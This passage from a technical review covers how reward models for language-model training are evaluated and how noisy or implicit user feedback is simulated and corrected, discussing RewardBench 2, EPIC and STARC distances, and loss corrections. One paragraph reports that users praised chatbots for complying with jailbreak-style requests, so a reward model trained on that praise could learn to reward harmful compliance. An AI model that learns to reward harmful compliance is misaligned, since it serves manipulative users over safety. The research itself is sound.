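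The results with PPO were different. The team trained the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models and reported each policy's average score on nine tests, using the best checkpoint from several training settings. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, with training prompts like those used for PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
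| The same, but with flipped training labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, with training prompts from another dataset | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score correlates with the PPO result at 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on flipped labels, the correlation is −0.72. So the benchmark can identify a reward model bad enough to damage the policy, but its ranking of the other 14 would have misled a developer. The reward model with the highest benchmark score also performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but with PPO it raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points.

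*RewardBench 2* attributes this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The gap remained when the team retrained with a weaker KL penalty. The paper concludes that a reward model for PPO should come from the same line of models as the policy and be trained on prompts similar to those used for PPO. It therefore advises developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

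The evidence for this advice is thin. It comes from one policy, and the reward models with a different origin all came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to Tulu because both were built from the same base model. A public reward model made with the same recipe also did poorly in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, even with two starting policies from the Llama family. These reward models may therefore have another weakness under reinforcement learning that accuracy tests don't detect.

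Other benchmarks would not have predicted the PPO results better. Across the 17 reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other sets of benchmark scores, including both parts of PPE. Accuracy on PPE's human comparisons, the best predictor in Frick and colleagues' study, has a correlation of −0.29 with the PPO results when the reward models with flipped labels are left out. This test used PPO instead of DPO and automatically scored tasks instead of human votes, so it doesn't show which change explains the different result.

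### Measuring overoptimization directly

The result of a training run depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as the reward model. The gap between best-of-N curves that Kim and colleagues measured in math avoids this, because it doesn't require training a policy. They sampled 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems and fitted the best-of-N formula from Gao and colleagues to both the share of correct answers $f$ and the predicted reward $g$. The gap, which they call the degree of overoptimization, is the area between the two curves relative to the area under $f$:

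$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(t) - g(t)|\,dt}{\int_0^k f(t)\,dt}.$$

Here $t$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $k$ is the greatest distance the samples reach. A value of 0 means the predicted reward tracks the true reward at every distance up to $k$.

Across the 14 reward models, γ explained more than 70% of the variance in the results of PPO training. It also closely predicted best-of-64 results on the same 500 problems and on problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. The PPO and exam results are better evidence that γ measures something general about the reward model than the result on the 500 problems, because γ itself comes from best-of-N on those problems.

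The method requires about 512,000 scored responses for each reward model and a way to check answers, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 less demanding accuracy tests, including the four described earlier, as possible substitutes. Using several incorrect responses helped only if they differed in more than style. When each problem had one correct response and three incorrect ones, accuracy explained 92% of the variance in γ if the incorrect responses came from different language models, but 21% if they were the same response written in three styles.

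The scoring method also affected how well a test predicted policy quality. The most predictive test used three correct and three incorrect responses, and gave credit only if every correct response scored higher than every incorrect one. Averaging over all nine pairs instead lowered the share of variance explained from 94% to 89%. The stricter test predicted best-of-N results well but PPO results less well. One test that explained about 90% of the variance in γ explained 74% of the variance in PPO results, while another test explained more than 83%. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO needs a steady training signal more than a perfect ranking.

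Outside math, the evidence covers only nine reward models, one policy and best-of-16 sampling. The tests with varied responses predicted coding results better than existing benchmarks did. For safety, where a language model judged the responses, the rank correlation was above 0.6 but the share of variance explained was not statistically significant.

### Newer benchmarks

Several later papers propose scores that correlate better with the quality of trained policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* modifies pairwise accuracy to avoid counting all ranking errors as equally harmful, because some, such as underrating a mediocre response, can speed up training. The modified versions usually predicted policy quality better for starting policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, but the correlation could still be weak. They also require an estimate of the true reward.

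*R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which write an explanation along with their verdict. On HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, the accuracy of the verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the results of RLHF training. A score that also checks whether the explanation is sound correlated at 0.95. The finding is plausible because a reward model that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may fail on new responses. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that accuracy had little chance to predict the results.

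Improvements over older benchmarks can be very small. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counseling dialogues, reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for *RewardBench 2*. Its significance levels correspond to nine reward models, so few that two models swapping ranks could account for the whole difference. The study also scores selected responses by their similarity to a real counselor's reply, which may undervalue good responses that say something different.

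*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models handle personal preferences and reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO performance than those of other benchmarks. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests whether a reward model's internal representations capture six dimensions of preference and finds that the results correlate strongly with the quality of the trained policies. Each paper proposes the benchmark it finds to be best, so independent comparisons on new policies would be more convincing.

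### Comparing reward functions without a constant shift

In a simulation, researchers often know the true reward and can compare it directly with the reward model's output. Mean squared error (MSE) is one such comparison, but it penalizes a constant shift in reward, which has no effect on the policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes such differences before comparing the rewards.

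For single responses to a prompt, EPIC takes a simple form. It first subtracts the average reward for the prompt:

$$c_r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

If $r$ increases by the same constant for every response to a prompt, so does the average, and the constant cancels. EPIC then turns the correlation $\rho$ between the two centered rewards into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho(c_{\hat r},\,c_{r^*})}{2}}.$$

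Correlation doesn't change when one reward is multiplied by a positive number, so EPIC ignores scale too. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposite ones. Centering also prevents a reward model from getting a high correlation just by predicting which prompts get high scores. For agents that act over many steps, EPIC cancels potential shaping, a bonus that the agent gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it.

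Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, generalized this approach to a family of distances called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. A STARC distance centers both rewards, divides each by its size and measures how far apart the results are:

$$D_{\mathrm{STARC}} = \left\| \frac{c_{\hat r}}{\|c_{\hat r}\|} - \frac{c_{r^*}}{\|c_{r^*}\|} \right\|.$$

For single responses, with size measured as the root mean square, this is twice the EPIC distance. The two measures differ when an action can have several outcomes, because STARC then also ignores how the reward is divided among them, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

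The table shows MSE and both distances, calculated on four equally likely responses with true rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Models C and D are from the previous section.

| Reward model | Scores | MSE | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus 0.5 | 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.53, 0.51, 0.49, 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Model D | 1.0, 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
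| Slightly reversed | 0.49, 0.498, 0.502, 0.51 | 0.14 | 1 | 2 |

The shifted reward has the highest MSE of the four, even though it leads to the same policy as the true reward. The reversed model has a much lower MSE, but it ranks responses in exactly the reverse order, and training on it would eventually produce the worst response. EPIC and STARC correctly place these two at opposite ends of the scale.

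However, model C scores far better than model D on both distances, although model D trained a much better policy in five updates. The distances reflect which policy is best under a reward, but a limited training run may never reach that policy. They also ignore the reward's scale, which is a drawback under a KL penalty because the best policy then depends on scale.

### What the distances guarantee

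Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the policy that is optimal under the reward model. The bound is proportional to the distance and to a factor $K$, which measures how much more often the optimal policies visit some situation than it appears in the test data. Like the bound based on MSE, it is useless when the test data rarely include the situations the policy moves toward.

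They demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze with a reward function called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. The table shows distances multiplied by 1,000 and the true return of a policy trained on each reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward function | EPIC, random movement | EPIC, expert movement | EPIC, mixture of both | True return |
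|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked identical to the true reward when the data came from an expert, who never goes near the false goal, but not when the data mixed expert and random movement. For the learned rewards, EPIC gave the same ranking with all three kinds of data, and low distances went with good policies, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The maze experiment covers only four learned reward functions, including a second one learned from demonstrations that did about as badly as the one in the table.

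STARC has stronger guarantees than EPIC. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the regret of moving from any policy to any other that the reward model rates at least as highly. They also prove that if the distance is large, following the reward model's preference causes substantial regret for some pair of policies. They show that EPIC lacks such guarantees when regret is measured relative to the range of true returns that policies can achieve. These are worst-case results, so a training run may still go well despite a large distance.

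They also tested how well different distances predicted regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC distance that used the same size measure. A different size measure raised STARC's correlation to 0.87, while an unsuitable one lowered EPIC's to 0.05. Distances are harder to estimate from samples in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent reward functions was about 0.9 when the true distance was 0, though the estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly.

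Both distances require the true reward. When it is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute reward model on a large dataset and measuring distances to that, much as RLHF experiments use a gold reward model. A reward model's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's distance from the true reward. For language models, developers would also need scores for several responses per prompt, and those responses should include the kinds that the trained policy will produce.

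### Rankings instead of true rewards

People can often rank examples even when they can't score them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is the Kendall correlation between a person's ranking of an agent's behavior and the ranking implied by the reward function. For single responses without ties, this equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. But it can also compare distributions of behavior, which lets people judge a policy's overall behavior.

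In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) evaluate reward models without collecting rankings from people. They start with examples of behavior that an expert prefers and use them to generate a series of policies, each with a higher true reward than the one before, without needing to know that reward. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient is the Spearman correlation between this order and the candidate reward model's ranking of the same policies.

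It outperformed existing metrics in a gridworld and in continuous control tasks, where an agent steers a simulated body. It is uncertain whether it would work for language models. PPE's Spearman metric also compares rankings of whole policies, in this case the 20 language models, and it had almost no relation to the quality of policies trained with the reward models.

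## How are biased and noisy feedback simulated, and what is the naive baseline?

Researchers can't directly measure how much errors in real users' feedback harm a reward model, because they don't know the users' true preferences. Instead they take a dataset of ratings, treat the ratings as the truth and train on a corrupted copy. The naive baseline is a reward model trained on the corrupted copy as if it were correct and complete. Two papers from 2026, by overlapping teams, use this method. As they describe it, the corruption shrinks the naive model's scores but doesn't systematically distort its ranking of responses, whereas feedback from real users can do both.

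### From ratings to corrupted labels

Pan and colleagues correct for wrong labels with a method called SelectiveRM. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for missing labels with a method called ImplicitRM. Both papers use the same three public datasets.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the ratings | Rating used |
|---|---|---|---|
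| HelpSteer | About 37,000 prompt-response pairs | People | Helpfulness, 0 to 4 |
| UltraFeedback | About 64,000 prompts, with responses from several models | GPT-4 | Overall score, 1 to 10 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Over 30,000 conversations | People and language models | Severity of harm, 0 to 3 |

The recipe has four steps:

1. Turn each rating into a label of 1 (good) or 0 (bad) by comparing it with a threshold.
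2. Corrupt the training labels. Pan and colleagues also corrupt the validation labels, which help to decide when training stops.
3. Train a reward model on the result. Both teams run each prompt and response through an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which they keep frozen, and train only a small network on its output.
4. Compare the predictions with the uncorrupted labels of a test set.

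Reducing the ratings to labels of 0 and 1 discards much of their information. If the threshold on UltraFeedback were 7, responses rated 8 and 10 would get the same label, and a reward model would score no higher for distinguishing them.

The choice of threshold also changes the task. Wang and colleagues use the median rating, while Pan and colleagues give the mean in their main text and the median in their appendix. The difference can matter a great deal on a scale as short as HelpSteer's. If the median is 3 and the mean is slightly lower, a rating of 3 counts as good under the mean but bad under the median.

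The published results show that the two teams' labels differ. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the test labels, so that variance equals MSE/(1 − R²). For HelpSteer, it is 0.091 in Pan and colleagues' results and 0.216 in Wang and colleagues'. With labels of 0 and 1, this means the less common label makes up about 10% of the test set in the first paper and 32% in the second. The two papers' MSEs on HelpSteer therefore can't be compared.

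### Flipped labels

In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, each label, good or bad, has a 20% chance of being flipped. They also test rates from 5% to 15%, and unequal rates, such as 10% for good labels and 20% for bad ones.

The naive baseline minimizes the usual loss $\ell$ on whatever labels it receives. Let $r^*$ be the true label of a response and $\rho$ the probability that the recorded label is wrong. Pan and colleagues split the expected loss on that response into two parts:

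$$\underbrace{(1-\rho)\,\ell(\hat r,\,r^*)}_{\text{clean part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\rho\,\ell(\hat r,\,1-r^*)}_{\text{noisy part}}.$$

The total loss is the average over all responses, and $\rho$ can differ between responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that naive training inevitably makes the model memorize errors, but the formula alone doesn't establish this. At $\rho = 0.2$, the clean part has four times the weight of the noisy part. With squared error or cross-entropy, their sum is lowest when the model predicts 0.8 for a good response and 0.2 for a bad one. These predictions are too cautious but on the correct side of 0.5. The best prediction moves to the wrong side only if $\rho$ is above 0.5.

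A reward model can't distinguish every good response from every bad one. Let $p$ be the share of good responses among those that look alike to the model. After flipping, the share with a good label is

$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p,$$

and this is what an ideal naive model predicts. A true rate of 0.9 becomes 0.74, and a true rate of 0.1 becomes 0.26. The compression adds $(0.2-0.4p)^2$ to the MSE, which is 0.04 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and nothing when $p$ is 0.5. It has a larger effect on the MAE. All the predictions lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so even the ideal naive model is off by at least 0.2 on every test label. Pan and colleagues' naive baseline has an MAE of 0.26 to 0.32 on the three datasets.

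But $0.2 + 0.6p$ increases with $p$, so the order of the responses stays the same and best-of-N sampling would pick the same one. GRPO's normalization would remove the compression. With a KL penalty and no normalization, developers could undo it by setting $\beta$ to 60% of its former value.

If a share $a$ of good labels and a different share $b$ of bad labels flip, the ideal naive prediction is $b + (1-a-b)\,p$, which still preserves the order as long as $a + b$ is less than 1.

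Flipping can still damage the ranking when data are limited, because it shrinks the gaps between responses without reducing the randomness of individual labels. At a 20% flip rate, estimating $p$ with the same precision takes at least 2.8 times as many labels. A flexible network that trains for too long can also fit individual flipped labels, which is the memorization Pan and colleagues refer to. They stop training after 30 epochs without improvement, which should limit the effect. Both problems come from too little data or too much training, and more labels would reduce them.

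More labels don't remove the bias if the error rate depends on the response. Suppose 90% of detailed technical answers are good, but labelers find them hard to judge and get 40% of them wrong. Among short, simple answers, 70% are good, and labelers get only 5% wrong. The share labeled good is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$ for the technical answers and $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.68$ for the simple ones. The naive model therefore scores the simple answers higher, and a larger dataset makes this wrong ranking more certain.

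Pan and colleagues present SelectiveRM as a remedy for this kind of noise, known as instance-dependent noise. Yet they specify their simulated noise only by the two flip rates, which depend on the true label and not on the response. They say they follow an earlier study's protocol, which may have added some variation. If the two rates are the whole description, their experiments test a milder problem than the one they set out to solve.

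### Hidden positives

Few people stop to rate a chatbot's response, but many copy a useful answer or share it. Wang and colleagues call such actions implicit feedback and use copying as their running example. In their model, a copy requires a user who is satisfied and who also acts:

$$Y = Y^* \times T,$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user is satisfied, $T$ is 1 if the user is one who acts, and $Y$ is 1 if the log shows a copy.

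| | User acts ($T=1$) | User doesn't act ($T=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** ($Y^*=1$) | Copy | No copy |
| **Dissatisfied** ($Y^*=0$) | No copy | No copy |

A copy reveals a satisfied user, but the other three groups look identical in the log. The naive baseline treats every uncopied response as bad. Let $p$ be the share of users whom a response satisfies, and let $e$ be the propensity, here the share of those satisfied users who copy it. The expected naive loss is

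$$\underbrace{p\,e\,\ell(\hat r,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(\hat r,0)}_{\text{correct labels}} \;+\; \underbrace{p\,(1-e)\,\ell(\hat r,0)}_{\text{wrong labels}}.$$

This is the same kind of split as for flipped labels, except that all the errors are in one direction. With cross-entropy or squared error, the ideal naive prediction is $p \times e$, the share of all users who copy the response.

The naive model multiplies each response's true rate by $e$, which preserves the ranking if $e$ is the same for every response but can reverse it if $e$ varies. Suppose response A is friendly advice that satisfies 80% of users, and 25% of those satisfied users copy it. Response B is a block of code that satisfies 40% of users, and 90% of those copy it. The naive model scores A at 0.20 and B at 0.36. A policy trained on these scores would learn to favor responses that people copy over responses that they like.

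The table shows how each corruption affects the ideal naive scores for these two responses. The added MSE is the average squared difference between the naive score and the true rate.

| Corruption | Score for A (true rate 0.80) | Score for B (true rate 0.40) | Added MSE | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | A |
| Each label has a 20% chance of flipping | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.008 | A |
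| 10% of satisfied users copy either response | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.324 | A |
| 25% of satisfied users copy A, 90% copy B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.181 | B |

The largest error in the table doesn't change the ranking, but an error little more than half as large reverses it. A low copying rate still does some harm because it shrinks the gap between A and B to a tenth of its true size. This cuts reward variance by a factor of 100, which slows training methods that don't rescale the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten would restore the gap, but no single multiplier could correct the scores in the last row.

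Wang and colleagues illustrate selection bias with users who often copy satisfying answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat. This difference does little harm to a policy, because training compares responses to the same prompt, and their order is correct if they all have the same propensity. The gaps between responses are smaller on prompts where people seldom copy, so those prompts have less influence without rescaling. The ranking can be wrong when users, even if equally satisfied, are more likely to copy one response to a prompt than another, as they might with a finished piece of code and an explanation in prose. An MSE over the whole test set counts differences in propensity as error both between prompts and within a prompt.

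### Does propensity vary in the simulation?

The three datasets contain no record of what users copied, so Wang and colleagues simulate it. In their appendix, they set the probability that a user acts to $0.5^{\,1-Y^*}$, which is 1 for a satisfied user and 0.5 for a dissatisfied one. The 0.5 has no effect on the data, because dissatisfied users leave no copy whether or not they act. If the simulation stopped there, every satisfied user would copy, and the naive baseline would receive perfect labels.

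To create hidden positives, Wang and colleagues then choose a number $\alpha$, the share of good responses that should show a copy, and mask or unmask good responses at random until the data match it. They vary $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in one experiment. Because random masking gives every good response the same chance of showing a copy, the simulation as described has hidden positives but no selection bias, and an ideal naive model would rank all responses correctly.

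Several of the rival methods come from positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and examples of unknown label. Wang and colleagues explain their results by saying that these methods assume every unlabeled response is equally likely to be good, and that selection bias violates this assumption. Taken literally, the assumption fails even without selection bias. If half of all satisfied users copy, an uncopied response A from the example has a 67% chance of having satisfied its user, while for B the chance is 25%. The standard methods instead require every good response to have the same chance of receiving a label, and random masking satisfies this condition. Any advantage ImplicitRM has over them in this simulation must therefore have a cause other than selection bias.

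Wang and colleagues offer evidence that propensity varies. When they froze the part of ImplicitRM that estimates it, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. But an estimate frozen at the wrong level would also lower R² if the true propensity were constant.

A stricter test would make copying depend on the response itself, for example by giving responses with code or lists a higher propensity to be copied than plain prose. The naive baseline would then make ranking errors that more data can't remove.

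### Estimates of noise in public datasets

How realistic is a flip rate of 20%? Pan and colleagues estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged as suspect | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
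| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source library based on the method in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). A model predicts the probability of each possible label for every example. If it assigns a high probability to a label other than the recorded one, the example is suspect. Cleanlab counts these cases to estimate how often each true label is recorded as each possible label, then uses the estimate to decide which examples to flag. The method assumes that the error rate depends only on the true label. They consider this assumption unrealistic for preferences, but their noise estimates depend on it.

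A label can be flagged as unlikely under the model even if the labeler made no mistake. In HH-RLHF and SHP, each response wins or loses against one other response. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 comparisons, exactly half the number of samples in the table, which suggests that the estimate treats each winner as a good response and each loser as a bad one. But a comparison only shows which response is better, and both could be good or both bad. Even if every comparison is correct, it is often impossible to tell from one response alone whether it won. If the labels were completely unpredictable, about half of them would disagree with any model's guesses, so the 47.77% estimate may be due more to the conversion to single labels than to careless labelers.

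The low estimates are also uncertain, because Cleanlab can't find errors that follow a learnable pattern. If GPT-4, whose ratings are treated as the true preferences in UltraFeedback, consistently overrated long responses, a model would learn to predict high ratings for them, and Cleanlab wouldn't flag the wrong labels. Pan and colleagues cite the low rates as a reason to treat the original labels of their three datasets as the truth, but the estimates support this only for random errors.

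InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If independent random mistakes caused all their disagreements, each labeler would be wrong about 16% of the time, so a flip rate of 20% is a plausible amount of noise for human comparisons. It is less plausible that noise affects every response equally often, since labelers tend to disagree most about responses that are hard to judge.

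### What real users' feedback looks like

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the feedback people give a chatbot in their next message without being asked. They used real conversations from two collections: LMSYS, which comes from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, which comes from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share their logs. In about 110 conversations, they labeled every user message after the first as positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for clarification.

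Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and in nearly all messages from the fifth onward. Most of it was negative and praise was rare, perhaps because dissatisfied users have a reason to write again, while satisfied users may just leave. In the ImplicitRM simulation, by contrast, the log records only satisfaction. Written replies and copies could therefore complement each other, although neither gives a fair sample of opinion.

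Praise was also a doubtful sign of quality. In both collections, the prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and Liu and colleagues found examples of users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. Prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality in WildChat but the lowest in LMSYS, where many of them were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. A reward model trained on the LMSYS praise might learn to reward harmful compliance. Flipping labels at random can't reproduce this problem, because the users really were satisfied and the error lies in treating their satisfaction as the goal.

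Extracting feedback from text adds errors. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback on a larger scale. On the fully labeled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. A training set built this way has both missing and wrong labels.

To see whether such feedback is useful for training, the team labeled responses good if they had drawn praise and bad if they had drawn complaints. They then trained two small language models on these responses with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labeled good or bad, without a reward model. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to MT-Bench's 80 short questions and to 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench.

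| Training | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS feedback | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| KTO on WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers to random LMSYS prompts | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |

Taking the feedback at face value helped Mistral-7B, especially with WildChat data, but made Vicuna-7B worse on the harder benchmark. Mistral-7B started with such low scores that training on almost any reasonable conversations might have helped. Ignoring the feedback and imitating a stronger model worked better in every column.

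Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of users' complaints. GPT-4o-mini either rewrote a criticized response using the user's complaint or answered the original prompt from scratch. The two responses were compared using FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the reward model that Pan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues later built on. On LMSYS, it preferred the rewritten response only 48% of the time when given the complaint, and 19% of the time without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that user feedback is a noisy training signal.

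Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the judges instead. They had language models revise responses with and without the user's feedback, then checked whether each revision fixed the problem the user had raised. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong language model judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

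These figures for real conversations are uncertain because the check for fixed problems was automated and agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The evidence is stronger for responses where the team had deliberately inserted errors, with a kappa of 0.81. On these responses, feedback raised the share of fixed errors from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. The judge also did better on them, but for the large model it still failed to prefer the only corrected response in 45% of cases.

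Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each piece of real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% did. Much of the rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Such feedback is misleading about what most other users want, even though it is accurate for the person who gives it. A reward model that sees only the original request would learn to give a low score to a good recipe, and would make this kind of error more often on requests where tastes differ most.

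## How do methods correct for biased and noisy feedback?

Most corrections change the training loss so that corrupted feedback leads to the reward model that clean feedback would have produced. This requires information the feedback doesn't contain, such as how often labelers make mistakes or how likely a satisfied user is to respond. A method that assumes the same error rate or propensity for every response can greatly reduce mean squared error (MSE), but with enough data it ranks the responses exactly as the naive baseline does.

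### Undoing known label flips

Suppose labelers mark a share $a$ of good responses as bad and a share $b$ of bad responses as good, and a developer knows both rates. The developer wants a corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss $\ell$ on the true label. For a good and a bad response respectively, this requires

$$(1-a)\,\tilde\ell(\hat r,1) + a\,\tilde\ell(\hat r,0) = \ell(\hat r,1), \qquad b\,\tilde\ell(\hat r,1) + (1-b)\,\tilde\ell(\hat r,0) = \ell(\hat r,0).$$

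Multiplying the first equation by $1-b$ and the second by $a$, then subtracting, eliminates $\tilde\ell(\hat r,0)$. The same trick eliminates $\tilde\ell(\hat r,1)$, and the solution is

$$\tilde\ell(\hat r,1) = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell(\hat r,1) - a\,\ell(\hat r,0)}{1-a-b}, \qquad \tilde\ell(\hat r,0) = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell(\hat r,0) - b\,\ell(\hat r,1)}{1-a-b}.$$

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, take this loss from earlier research on noisy labels and apply it to recommender systems, which predict what users will like. The loss requires $a + b < 1$, so that a good label is still evidence of a good response.

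With squared error, the correction amounts to replacing each label of 1 with $(1-b)/(1-a-b)$ and each label of 0 with $-b/(1-a-b)$. If 20% of all labels flip, the new labels are 1.33 and −0.33. A good response gets 1.33 in 80% of cases and −0.33 in the rest, so its average label is 1. A bad response's average label is 0.

Statisticians call such a loss unbiased, meaning that it equals the clean loss on average over the random flips and the responses in the data. The two losses can still differ on any one dataset, and the average gives little information about responses that the data rarely contain. Even a perfect correction therefore gives the policy only the guarantee that clean labels would have given, and that guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the data.

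The correction also adds noise. The gap between the two new labels is $1/(1-a-b)$, or 1.67 at a flip rate of 20%. At 40%, the gap is 5 (the labels are 3 and −2), so each label gives little information about its response and the developer needs many more of them. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's error that grows with the same factor.

With cross-entropy, the corrected loss can also fall without limit. At a flip rate of 20%, the loss for a recorded good label is $-1.33\log\hat r + 0.33\log(1-\hat r)$, which goes to negative infinity as $\hat r$ approaches 1. A flexible network can therefore keep lowering its training loss by becoming certain of every recorded label, including the wrong ones, which is the memorization that the correction is supposed to prevent. Li and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the corrected loss stays within fixed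 limits.

### Adding the noise to the prediction

Forward correction leaves the labels alone and converts the prediction instead. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that a response is truly good, the predicted probability of a good label is

$$\hat q = (1-a)\,\hat p + b\,(1-\hat p) = b + (1-a-b)\,\hat p.$$

Training then minimizes the ordinary cross-entropy between $\hat q$ and the noisy labels. The cross-entropy is lowest when $\hat q$ equals the actual share of good labels, which happens when $\hat p$ equals the true rate. For example, a 20% flip rate turns a true rate of 0.9 into 0.74, and solving $0.2 + 0.6\,\hat p = 0.74$ gives $\hat p = 0.9$. With more than two possible labels, the flip rates form a transition matrix, and the method multiplies the predicted probabilities by it. Pan and colleagues use the version from Patrini and colleagues (2017) as one of the baselines for SelectiveRM.

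The forward correction loss is never negative, so it avoids the problem with cross-entropy. It has the same minimum as the clean loss if the data are plentiful and the model is flexible enough to reach it, but it isn't an unbiased estimate of the clean loss.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss for comparisons. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the response that the labeler chose minus the score of the other response, and let $\eta$ be the share of comparisons that labelers get wrong. With $c = \eta/(1-\eta)$, the loss is

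$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+c}{e^{\Delta}+1} = -\log\big[(1-\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big] + \log(1-\eta).$$

The right-hand side is the forward-corrected loss with a single flip rate, plus a constant. The standard loss has its largest gradients on comparisons where the model most confidently disagrees with the label, and many of these may be labeling errors. At $\Delta = -5$, the size of its gradient is 0.99, while that of the corrected loss with $\eta = 0.2$ is only 0.02. The corrected loss has its largest gradient, 0.33, at $\Delta = -0.69$, so training concentrates on pairs that the model barely separates.

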